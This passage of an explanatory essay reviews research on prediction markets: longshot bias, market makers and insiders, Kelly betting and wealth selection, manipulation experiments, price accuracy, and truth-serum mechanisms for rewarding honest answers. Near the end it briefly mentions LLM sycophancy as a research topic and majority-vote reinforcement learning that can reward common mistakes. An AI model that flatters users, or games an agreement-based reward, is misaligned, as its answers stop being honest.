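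In Bürgi and colleagues' full sample, the fitted line has "Yes" buyers losing money at prices below about 51 cents and making money above that, as we would expect if traders favor longshots. For entertainment markets alone, it has them losing at every price. Avaneesh Deleep and colleagues studied markets on whether someone will say a particular word. Quantpedia's *How Wise is the Crowd in Prediction Markets* reports that the apparent longshot bias in these markets disappeared once the researchers accounted for how close each contract was to its end, and that traders were overpaying for "Yes" in general.

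To profit from a market's bias, a trader has to know which bias it is. Someone who always buys favourites would buy "Yes" at 90 cents, which is a mistake if the market overprices "Yes".

### How makers survive better-informed traders

A maker's standing offer is open to everyone, including people who already know the answer. In stock trading, makers usually widen the spread so that ordinary traders cover what the makers lose to informed ones. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) ask in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* whether this can work on Kalshi, and they come closest to separating the three sources of profit.

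The study used 41.6 million trades from two kinds of market. "Single-name" markets concern one person or company, such as whether a chief executive will leave, so a few insiders may know the answer. "Broad-based" markets concern things like inflation or the S&P 500 share index, which hardly anyone can know in advance. The same exchange hosts both, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

Let α be the share of takers who are informed, ℓ the maker's loss per contract to an informed taker, s her income from the spread, and σ the amount by which an uninformed taker overpays. She at least breaks even if

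s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ.

Suppose the price is 50 cents and 20% of takers know the answer. The maker loses 50 cents on each contract they buy, which averages 10 cents across all contracts. Bartlett and O'Hara found that takers typically paid about 3 cents more than the middle of the spread. That alone would cover the maker's losses only if no more than 6% of takers were informed. To break even with 20% informed, the maker would need the other takers to overpay by another 8.75 cents on average.

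Takers did overpay for "Yes" in single-name markets. They bought it in 60% of their trades, though only 31% of the markets settled that way, and it was too expensive across the whole range of prices. Makers earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract in these markets, where insiders were a greater danger, and 0.82 cents in broad-based markets. Bartlett and O'Hara suggest that events a few people have secret information about, such as what a celebrity will do, also attract the most enthusiastic "Yes" buyers.

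One example is a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026. According to the Wall Street Journal, his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought "No". The price of "Yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. Makers still earned $29,274, because other takers bought 518,000 "Yes" contracts at an average of 19 cents. These buyers lost roughly $98,000 in total, of which about $69,000 went through the makers to people who had bought "No".

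Makers, however, lost about $85,000 during Netflix's earnings call in a market on whether the company would say "Warner Bros". When a co-chief executive said "Warner Brothers", the price of "Yes" shot up. Traders who had read Kalshi's rules knew that only the exact phrase counted and bought "No" for the next 40 minutes. They won because they knew better than others what would settle the contract, not because they had private information about Netflix.

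The profit figures ignore fees and assume that makers hold their contracts until settlement. Kalshi's data cannot confirm that assumption, so Bartlett and O'Hara checked Polymarket, where makers held 92% of their positions to the end in markets on single events. The share of informed takers is harder to establish because Kalshi's records don't identify them, and the evidence is indirect. When takers in single-name markets bought mostly one side at prices between 30 and 70 cents, that side won more often and makers did worse. One-sided buying in broad-based markets predicted neither result.

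Another way to separate knowledge from good prices is to compare how often traders pick the winning side with how much they earn. Joshua Della Vedova did this for 222 million trades. According to Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, ordinary traders picked the winner 51.3% of the time and lost money, while automated traders were right about half the time and earned $133 million. A trader who pays 90 cents for contracts that win 88% of the time is usually right but loses an average of 2 cents on each. Della Vedova found that the more accurate traders tended to buy after the news had already moved the price. He credits the automated traders' profit to patient orders and early positions. Their accuracy rules out superior skill at picking sides, but the profit could come from the spread, the crowd's bias or both, because a patient seller of overpriced "Yes" contracts also gets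 good prices.

### Knowing the event better

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked directly for evidence of knowledge in the trades of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts from 2023 to 2025, in a paper that LeCompte summarises in *Wisdom of a Few?*. They compared the direction of each account's trades with what random choices would have produced, and counted an account as skilled if it did much better than chance. About 3.1% of accounts were skilled. Together with market makers, who were 0.1% of accounts, they took more than 30% of the profits. On later trades, 44% of the skilled accounts still qualified, whereas only a few percent would be expected to if their earlier results had been pure luck.

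This test separates skill from luck better than profit does. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the accounts with the highest total profits showed skill. But the test doesn't fully separate traders who know about the event from those who know the crowd's biases. Someone who bought "No" in every market where people overpay for "Yes" would also beat random choices without learning anything about the events. The Jerusalem Post reports that the skilled accounts tended to react first to new information and pushed prices toward the eventual outcome, which is evidence that they knew more about the events.

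Some traders know the answer because they have inside information. As Bartlett and O'Hara note, Kalshi has punished a candidate for betting on his own election and a media company's employee for using unreleased material to bet. On Polymarket, Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts that opened shortly before an event and stopped trading after it. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time. Longshots are by definition expected to lose most of the time, and in other markets their buyers often do even worse than the price implies. The Polymarket evidence is circumstantial, since neither a new account nor a winning bet proves that its owner had inside information.

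Bartlett and O'Hara cite another study, by Mitts and Ofir, that screened over 210,000 suspicious account-market pairs and estimated abnormal profits at about $143 million. Insiders could therefore account for a noticeable share of all winnings. But in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues consider insider trading an unlikely explanation for the largest winners. The biggest winners on Polymarket mostly trade on many events, while an insider usually knows about one.

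### A few accounts take most of the profit

The Wall Street Journal analyzed 1.6 million Polymarket accounts that had traded since November 2022. It found that 0.1% of them, fewer than 2,000, took 67% of the profits, or nearly half a billion dollars, according to The Deep Dive's *Polymarket Profits Concentrated*. More than 70% of users lost money, according to JBizNews' *0.1% Of Polymarket Accounts Take Home 67% Of All Profits, Investigation Finds*. A typical user was down between $1 and $100, while the worst tenth had lost $4,000 on average. A Kalshi spokeswoman told the Journal that Kalshi had 2.9 losing users for every winning one over the previous month.

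Akey and colleagues analysed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of users who made a profit took 76.5% of the profits. This figure isn't directly comparable with the Journal's, which covers a different group. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* puts Akey and colleagues' sample at 2.4 million users, of whom 69% lost money. At most about 740,000 users therefore made a profit, and the top 1% of them would be at most about 7,400 accounts, or 0.3% of the whole sample.

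Concentrated profits can arise without any skill. Suppose 1,000 people each spend $10 on contracts that cost 1 cent and have a 1% chance of winning, each on a different event. About ten of them will win $990 each, and the rest will lose their $10. The luckiest 1% or so will have taken all the profits, although every price was right. Bets like these are common on Polymarket. *You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the study by Akey and colleagues found that 63% of trades took place at extreme prices.

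However, Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tend to post offers and unsuccessful ones tend to accept them, a consistent difference that luck alone would not produce. In the earlier version of their paper, a trader who only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them. A losing trader might not do better by posting offers, because the people who post them may also have better software, more time or better forecasts. The winners' offers also turned out well compared with the final outcomes, which would happen if they understood the events, sold overpriced contracts or earned the spread. Akey and colleagues show how the winners traded, but not which of these explains their profits. They also caution that the winners' modest tendency to keep winning from month to month may reflect which traders stay in the sample.

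Researchers studying who makes money have to know who was the maker and who was the taker in each trade, and that is easy to get wrong. Dubach compared trade directions inferred from Polymarket's public price feed with those recorded on the blockchain. They agreed only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In one week of trading, using the recorded directions instead reversed the sign of the measured trading cost in 67% of the markets he could compare. Researchers who relied on the feed could conclude that takers were earning the spread when they were paying it.

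### Do the largest traders win or lose?

Deleep and colleagues found that the traders with the most capital, or "whales", lose money on average to people who place small orders. They suspect that many whales bet out of political conviction and pay too much for the outcome they believe in. This seems to contradict the finding that a tiny group takes most of the profit.

The two findings don't conflict, because the studies choose their groups differently. The Journal ranked accounts by profit, so its top group had to consist of winners. Deleep and colleagues ranked accounts by size and then looked at how they did. Suppose ten accounts bet $1 million each, nine lose $100,000 and one gains $600,000. Together they have lost $300,000, but the one winner appears near the top of a ranking by profit. An account that posts thousands of $50 offers can appear beside it without making a large bet.

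Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* cites a study in which only traders with more than $500,000 of activity had positive returns. This seems hard to reconcile with whales losing money, but activity is a different measure from capital. A program that trades the same $1,000 five hundred times reaches $500,000 of activity, while someone who puts $400,000 on one candidate and waits does not. Busy market makers could therefore be earning money while wealthy enthusiasts lose it. Confirming this would require ranking the same accounts by both measures and separating makers from takers.

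### What profits cannot show

Even if we knew the source of every dollar a trader made, we wouldn't know how the trader had affected the price. Suppose enthusiasts are paying 15 cents for a contract that is worth 10. One trader offers contracts at 15 cents and sells 1,000 of them. She earns 5 cents on each, or $50 on average, and the price stays at 15 cents. Another trader accepts every bid from 15 cents down to 10, selling 2,000 contracts at an average price of 12.5 cents. He also earns $50 on average from the same bias, but he brings the price down to 10 cents.

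The makers in Bartlett and O'Hara's study resemble the woman who sells at 15 cents. Much of their income depends on takers continuing to overpay, and that income would disappear if enough competing sellers pushed "Yes" down to a fair price. But a standing offer can make a price more accurate. If the enthusiasts would have bid the contract up to 20 cents without her offer, she has kept the error at 5 cents instead of 10, while collecting those 5 cents from every buyer. We can't tell from records of trades and settlements whether she did, because they don't include what the price would have been without her offer.

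## Do profits made from biased traders make prices more accurate?

A trader who sells overpriced contracts at 15 cents may not change today's price. But she now has more money for her next bet, and her buyers have less. If this continues, most of the money in the market should end up with the people who judge events best, and their opinions should set the price.

### How winnings change the price

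Suppose that every trader follows the Kelly rule, a formula for the size of a bet that makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Someone who stakes everything each time will sooner or later lose it all, while someone who always stakes the same small sum can't build on earlier winnings. If a "Yes" contract costs m and a trader believes the probability is p, the Kelly rule tells her to spend this fraction of her wealth on "Yes":

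(p − m) / (1 − m).

If p is below m, she spends (m − p)/m of her wealth on "No" instead.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that when everyone bets this way, the price at which purchases of "Yes" and "No" balance is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth:

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where wᵢ is trader i's share of all the money in the market.

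Suppose the engineer bets on a long series of bridges, each of which really has a 70% chance of opening on time. She has $100 and believes the chance is 70%. Her only rival also has $100 but believes it is 50%, so the first contract costs 60 cents. She spends a quarter of her money on "Yes", he spends a sixth of his on "No", and each gets about 42 contracts. If the bridge opens on time, she has $116.67 and he has $83.33, so the next price is 61.7 cents. If it doesn't, she has $75 and he has $125, so the next price is 57.5 cents.

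Every bridge that opens on time multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Every late one multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. In 50 rounds, 35 bridges will typically open on time and 15 will be late, so she ends up with

1.4³⁵ × 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 61

times as much money as he has, and the price is 69.7 cents. She profits from his error, and because she profits, the error disappears from the price. She needs time, though. After ten rounds she typically has only 2.3 times his wealth, and the price is still about 64 cents. She also needs ordinary luck, since there is a chance of about 8% that 30 or fewer of the 50 bridges open on time, which would leave him ahead.

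A statistician who started by giving the two beliefs equal probability would do the same multiplications after each result, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The market price always equals this statistician's forecast, even though neither trader ever changes their mind.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks to make the market's prices inaccurate. The guarantee uses log loss, which is −ln of the probability a forecast gave to what actually happened. Over any number of rounds, the price's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. This limit is 0.69 for the engineer, who starts with half the money, and 6.9 for a trader who starts with a thousandth.

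Many real bettors stake only part of what the Kelly rule recommends. A trader who stakes a fraction λ of the recommended amount bets exactly as if she followed the full rule but believed the probability was λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is her own estimate and m is the market price. The price then weights each trader by wealth times λ, so more confident traders influence the price more, whether or not they are right. When Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who each staked a fifth of the recommended amount, the price kept swinging with recent outcomes long after the true frequency had become clear.

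### When the better forecaster doesn't end up with the money

The Kelly rule is a strong assumption, and economists have asked whether money still moves to accurate traders without it. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, shows that it does if the traders are equally patient and each decides how much to save. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extend the result to any economy with complete markets, meaning that people can trade on every possible future outcome. In *The Market Organism* (2006), they summarise each trader's prospects in a single number:

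ln β − D(q‖p).

D(q‖p) is the relative entropy of the true probability q from the trader's belief p. β measures patience, or how much the trader values spending next period compared with spending now. Any trader whose number is below the market's highest eventually loses practically everything. In a complete market, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives.

A patient trader can take over a market from a more accurate one. In the simplest case, β is the share of wealth that a trader keeps invested each round. The rival's error lowers the log of his wealth relative to the engineer's by an average of D(0.7‖0.5), or 0.082, per round. If he spends 2% of his wealth between rounds and she spends 10%, his lower spending raises that figure by ln(0.98/0.90), or 0.085, so he slowly takes over the market. The price then moves to 50 cents even though she was right.

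Selection can also make an accurate price less accurate. Suppose two equally rich and equally patient Kelly bettors put the probability of an event in each round at 60% and 80%, and the true probability is 70%. Their errors cancel, so the price starts at 70 cents, which is exactly right. But 60% is slightly closer to the truth than 80% in relative entropy, so the trader who believes 60% gradually collects the money. After 1,000 rounds, she typically has about 700 times as much as the other trader, and the price is 60 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this criticism of the standard models, in which selecting the most accurate trader eliminates any accuracy a crowd gains when opposite biases cancel.

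Mistaken traders may also survive when markets are incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which optimists push an asset's price so high that rational traders prefer to spend their money now instead of saving it. This choice is sensible, but it leaves the rational traders with little influence on prices because they save so little.

Real prediction markets are far from complete. In the theory, a mistaken trader can stake all his future income and lose it for good, but on Kalshi or Polymarket he loses only what is in his account and can deposit part of his next salary. New bettors also keep arriving. A bias that many people share can therefore last as long as they are willing to lose money on it, however much the people betting against them have made.

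### Why traders with money may hold back

Even when a market has enough skilled traders, they may not bet enough to correct a price. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with a hypothetical bet that looks risk-free. Two identical contracts for delivering German government bonds trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt is sure to make 5,000 marks by the delivery date, but she has to deposit 6,500 marks with the exchanges as security.

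Suppose the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000. The Frankfurt exchange immediately charges her 5,000 marks for her loss so far. The bet is still certain to pay off, and new bets like it have become twice as profitable. But if she can't find 5,000 marks today, she has to close her position at a loss, which means buying in Frankfurt, where the price is already too high.

Traders who manage other people's money have a further problem. Their clients don't understand the strategy and can only see the results. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a manager whose investments return x times their value is left with

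ax + 1 − a

times the original funds, where a measures how strongly clients react. If a is 3 and a $100 million fund loses 10%, it shrinks to $70 million, because clients withdraw $20 million on top of the $10 million loss. Tiger Management lost clients in this way while it was right about technology stocks. Managers who foresee such withdrawals bet less from the start, and the correction is weakest when prices are furthest from their true values.

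Prediction markets avoid part of this problem. In the Kalshi inflation trade, both sides paid in full at the start, so neither could face a demand for more money. But that money was tied up until settlement. If a contract priced at 95 cents is worth 96.5 cents, buying it earns 1.6% on average. A trader who has to wait a year for settlement would do better with a bank deposit at 3%, unless the exchange pays interest too. A small pricing error can therefore persist in a market that settles far in the future, even if everyone knows about it.

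### Whose opinion does the price express?

Under the Kelly rule, the price is an average of beliefs. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, shows how much this depends on the way people bet. He assumes that traders don't mind risk and have limited budgets, which are unrelated to what they believe. Such a trader puts her whole budget on one side, however slight her advantage. At a price of 75 cents, a "Yes" buyer pays three times as much per contract as a "No" buyer, so the two sides balance only if "Yes" buyers hold 75% of the money. In general, the price m settles where

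m = the share of traders who believe the probability is above m.

If the price is m, the average belief can then lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m². In October 2002, a contract that would pay if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq by June 2003 cost 75 cents. On Manski's assumptions, three-quarters of the traders thought the chance was above 75%, but their average estimate could have been anything from 56% to 94%.

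Suppose a crowd's beliefs are spread evenly between 80% and 100% and the true probability is 90%, so the crowd is right on average. Manski's condition gives a price of about 83 cents, because at that price five-sixths of the traders want "Yes". If the same people had equal wealth and bet by the Kelly rule, the price would be 90 cents. The prices differ because a Kelly bettor who believes 99% stakes far more than one who believes 84%, whereas Manski's traders stake everything in both cases.

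Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that the price is usually close to the average belief across many plausible models. How close depends mainly on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) objects that Manski's point is not relevant, since supporters of these markets only need the price to predict the event well. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish how well prices predict events. In the example, the price was 7 points off even though the crowd knew the answer.

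### Reacting to trades that carry no information

So far the traders have kept their own opinions, but real traders also watch each other, because a large purchase may come from someone who knows something. If the buyer knew nothing, others can end up copying a trade that carried no information. *Information Mirages in Experimental Asset Markets* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1991) tested how often this happens. About half of the trading periods included insiders who knew the asset's value, and the other traders weren't told which ones. In 47 periods without insiders, there were four clear mirages, in which prices moved as though someone had inside information. All four came early in a session and faded. With practice, traders learned to tell whether insiders were present from clues such as the speed of trading.

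A manipulator deliberately tries to make the price misleading, perhaps to make a candidate look popular. Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* that this may backfire. Their model resembles Kyle's, with an added trader who wants the price near some target and will lose money to get it there. If the other traders know roughly what she wants, they allow for it, and her average target has no effect on the price. If they are unsure, her trades add to the noise that informed traders profit from, so more people pay to become informed, and the average price can become more accurate.

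Hanson, Oprea and David Porter tested manipulation in a laboratory market in 2006. They built on an earlier design in which an asset has one of three values and each trader learns one value it doesn't have, so the traders know the answer collectively but not individually. They paid some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. These traders bid higher, but the others demanded higher prices to sell, and the price was as accurate as without manipulation.

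Later laboratory work makes this result look less secure. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that manipulators with enough money could mislead people who relied on the price. *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) reports a larger replication of Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder's 1988 experiment, the source of the three-value design. The replication found little evidence that traders pooled their information, although they did so reliably in a modified version of the market.

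### Shocking 817 markets

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They ran their experiment on Manifold, a site with thousands of small markets where people traded in a play currency that they could convert into charity donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought "Yes" in one group until each market's price rose by 5 percentage points, bought "No" in another until it fell by 5, and did nothing in the third. Because the assignment was random, lasting differences between the groups can be attributed to the bets.

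The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the "Yes" and "No" groups. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. It would have closed if other traders had recognised that the bets carried no information and reversed their effect.

The correction was faster where more people were trading. In markets with at least the median number of traders, it reached 33% after a week, compared with 17% in the rest. It reached 47% when the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where traders could see another forecast, and 23% otherwise, though this difference could be partly chance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect the correction.

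The incentive to correct the shocks was also small. In a follow-up on 110 markets with a currency that people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. If a price starts at an accurate 50 cents, $15.72 buys about 30 contracts. Reversing the trade then earns about 2 cents per contract, or 60 cents in all, and few people would research a question for that amount. The effect on prices shrank over the following six days but did not disappear. In markets with recent trading, using real money made no clear difference to how much of the shock was reversed.

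Low rewards are only part of the explanation. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, 11 cautious traders with fixed and widely different opinions undid only about 40% of a shock, because none would risk enough to undo the rest. If traders also treated the new price as evidence, the shock lasted longer, and if they adopted the price as their own belief, the shock never faded. This helps reconcile the experiment with the 2006 laboratory result. The laboratory traders allowed for bids they had reason to think were inflated, whereas Manifold users had little reason to suspect a modest bet that left the price looking plausible.

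Nobody has run such an experiment on the largest markets. A 5-point shock to a presidential election market would cost far more, and it would attract more traders with more to gain from reversing it. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that it might still last longer, because reversing it would take as much money as causing it, and other traders might assume that anyone betting so much must know something.

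People who use a price also have to decide whether to trust it. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), participants played managers who could base a decision on a market's price. The managers made too little use of the price when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led them to make worse decisions even when there was none.

### How accurate are the prices?

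Prices are accurate in one sense, called calibration, if events priced at 70 cents happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines calibration using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, mostly on Kalshi. Prices in political markets were persistently too close to 50%, so favourites priced at 70 cents won more than 70% of the time. In weather markets close to settlement, prices were too far from 50%. Large political trades on Kalshi were associated with prices even closer to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that big bettors correct mistakes, though this pattern was less certain on Polymarket.

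Either of the earlier obstacles could produce the error in political markets. Manski's traders price a 90% favourite at 83 cents, and a trader who noticed the low price would often have to tie up money for months to profit from it. The study describes the error but doesn't establish which explanation, if either, is correct.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who gives every party a 50% chance in a long series of two-party elections may be perfectly calibrated and know nothing. Researchers also use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

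*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses such scores to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with models based on polls. In the national presidential race, both exchanges beat every model, and Kalshi also beat every model in the state and Senate races. The study also tests whether someone who believed a rival forecast could have profited by trading against the market. On control of the House of Representatives, someone trading on the forecast from the polling site FiveThirtyEight would have gained 32 cents per dollar staked on Kalshi and 40 cents on Polymarket. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had little trading, were also less accurate. The presidential result is weaker evidence than the number of daily prices suggests, because there was only one election. When polls miss in the same direction in many states,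 a market that leans the other way for any reason will look accurate in all of them.

More trading does not guarantee a better price. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 election campaign. Prices favored the correct outcome in 78% of Kalshi's markets and 67% of Polymarket's, while PredictIt, a much smaller exchange with tight limits on stakes, did best. This measure can mislead if the exchanges covered different questions. Even perfectly accurate prices of 60 cents favor the wrong outcome 40% of the time, so an exchange with many close contests will look worse than one with easy questions.

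Forecasters can also do well without trading for profit. Rasooly and Rozzi cite comparisons in which Manifold predicted the 2022 US midterm elections more accurately than several real-money markets, and in which Metaculus, whose users submit forecasts without trading, was slightly more accurate than Manifold.

Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal on 2026 election results in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that the markets missed. A few such surprises are consistent with accurate prices, since one in five candidates with a 20% chance should win. Before the US midterms, Yglesias (2026) observed in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that the markets largely agreed with the polls and seemed to add little to them. Traders read polls too, so market prices can look accurate just by reflecting published polls.

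After the November vote, the New York Times compared the markets with election forecasts and found that the markets did no better for most of the campaign, but did better near Election Day as polls went out of date, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) likewise found that the markets mostly did better than late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. In those last days, traders could still react to news and had only a short wait until the result settled their bets.

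## What can be rewarded when no outside event settles the question?

Election bettors can be paid because officials eventually count the votes. Many other questions have no outcome that can be used this way. Nobody will observe how many jobs a tax cut created or whether a hotel was really pleasant, and some forecasts concern dates too distant for any trader to wait for. A mechanism can still pay people for answering such questions, but it can only compare their answers with other people's.

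### Paying for agreement

Under the simplest rule, two people answer the same question and each receives $1 if their answers match. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical crowd asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, in which 80% wrongly answer "Yes" and 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg.

Ann knows about Harrisburg and knows that most of the crowd doesn't. The other person, Ben, comes from that crowd and answers honestly. If Ann tells the truth, she has a 20% chance of matching him and earns 20 cents on average. If she says "Yes", she earns 80 cents on average. She does best by repeating the misconception, so whoever pays for the answers hears it from her too. Asking more people makes this worse. If the rule paid for matching the majority of a large crowd, Ann would earn nothing for the truth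 and $1 for the popular mistake.

In test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, an AI model answers the same question many times, and the training rewards each answer that matches the most common one. This can improve reasoning when the most common answer is usually right, but it also rewards a mistake whenever that mistake is the most common answer.

### Paying for a forecast of someone else's report

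In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a method called peer prediction, which can reward honesty even from someone with an unusual opinion. It converts Ann's answer into a forecast of Ben's and uses a proper scoring rule to pay her for the forecast's accuracy.

Suppose a website wants reviews of a blender. Everyone knows that half of all blender models are well made, that a well-made one satisfies 85% of buyers, and that a badly made one satisfies 45%. A buyer who likes her blender has some evidence that the model is well made, so she should put the probability that another buyer will like it at 71%. A buyer who dislikes hers should put it at 54%.

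Ann dislikes her blender. If the website paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, she would still write "good", because Ben probably liked his. Under peer prediction, the website treats a "bad" review as a 54% forecast that Ben will write "good", and a "good" review as a 71% forecast. Suppose it pays $10 plus $10 times the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave Ben's actual review. Ann thinks the chance is 54%, so "bad" earns her $3.09 on average and "good" earns her $2.40.

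The website can do this only if it knows the probabilities that buyers have in mind. It also relies on Ben being honest. If every buyer writes "good" regardless of the blender, each review produces a 71% forecast that always comes true, and each buyer earns $6.60. Honest buyers earn only $3.68 on average, so they would all gain by agreeing to always write "good".

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

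Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the organiser to know those probabilities. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the crowd will give each possible answer. Someone who gives answer k then scores

ln(fₖ/gₖ) + α × [f₁ ln(y₁/f₁) + f₂ ln(y₂/f₂) + …].

Here fₖ is the share of the crowd that gave answer k, and gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The y's are the person's own predictions, and α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The first term, the information score, is positive if her answer is more common than the crowd predicted. The bracketed term, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

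In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' Philadelphia crowd, people who answer "Yes" predict that 95% will agree with them. Those who know about Harrisburg predict 80%, which is exactly right. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 92% for "Yes" and 6.6% for "No". With α at 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
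| "No" (correct) | 20% | 6.6% | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 |
| "Yes" | 80% | 92% | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

If Ann had switched to "Yes" and kept her prediction, she would have scored −0.14 instead of 1.11. The scores add up to zero over the whole crowd, so the 20% gain in total what the 80% lose.

Prelec rewards answers that are more common than predicted because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who knows the answer is Harrisburg expects more people to say so than someone who believes it is Philadelphia does. Whatever Ann's answer is, she should therefore expect the rest of the crowd to underestimate how common it is. An unusual answer still scores badly if it is rarer than predicted. If the crowd predicted that 5% would say "Pittsburgh" on a longer list of options and only 1% did, that 1% would have an information score of −1.61.

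The argument assumes that the crowd is large and that its members start from the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed. Given that distribution, each person's opinion must be an independent draw from it, and people with different opinions must make different predictions. Each person must also expect the others to be honest.

Even then, the rule rewards honest opinions, which may be wrong. If nobody had heard of Harrisburg, everyone could answer honestly and the crowd would still choose Philadelphia. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer whose actual share of the votes most exceeds the share people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer. In the example this is "No", although four in five people said "Yes". The method works only if a minority know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake.

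### When everyone lies together

If the whole crowd agrees in advance to answer "Yes" and to predict that 100% will do so, everyone scores exactly zero. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) prove in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that in a large group no shared rule for answering can earn a higher information score than honesty. That makes the truth serum harder to game than the blender reviews, but once a crowd has settled on "Yes", nobody has a reason to answer differently. On a yes-or-no question, if everyone said the opposite of what they think and predicted accordingly, they would also earn as much as honest people, because the formula treats the two answers alike.

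Later designs remove some of these weaknesses. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes found a version that works with as few as three people on yes-or-no questions. The "peer truth serum" designed by Boi Faltings and colleagues doesn't ask for predictions, and it pays more for a match if the matching answer has been rare in the past. In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed comparing answers across questions. For example, Ann could gain $1 if she and Ben agree on an essay's grade and lose $1 if her grade for one essay matches his grade for a different one. If both always say "good", the gain and the loss cancel.

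A shared shortcut can also defeat a scheme that pays graders for agreeing more often about the same essay than across different essays. If Ann and Ben both grade essays by length, their grades match on the same essay but often differ across different ones, so they get paid without reading anything. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that peer prediction can't avoid this problem when participants share such an easy-to-observe cue. They found that it can be better to have a trusted grader check a random sample, pay participants for agreeing with that grader on the sample, and pay them a flat fee for the rest.

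### Markets that settle themselves

A market can also use its own last forecast in place of an outside event. Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen proposed such a self-resolving market in 2023. People forecast one after another, and the market may end at random after each forecast. It pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and everyone else as if the final forecast were the true probability.

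Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, a trader then earns the average of her "Yes" and "No" payoffs, using the final forecast as the probability of "Yes". If b is $100, the engineer moves the price from 50% to 70%, and the final forecast is 70%, she earns $8.23, the same as her average gain when the bridge itself settled the bet.

She has a reason to be honest if the last forecaster is honest, has seen her forecast and knows something more. She can't predict whether that extra knowledge will push the estimate up or down, so her best guess of the final forecast is her own 70%. She might try to mislead later forecasters, but if enough of them bring their own information, she can't move the final forecast far. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that anyone who is dishonest while everyone else is honest can gain only slightly.

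If she instead expects the last forecaster to ignore her evidence and say 40%, she loses $17.19 by reporting honestly and earns $2.01 by moving the price to 40%. She profited from such people when the bridge settled the market, but here she has to match their forecast to make money.

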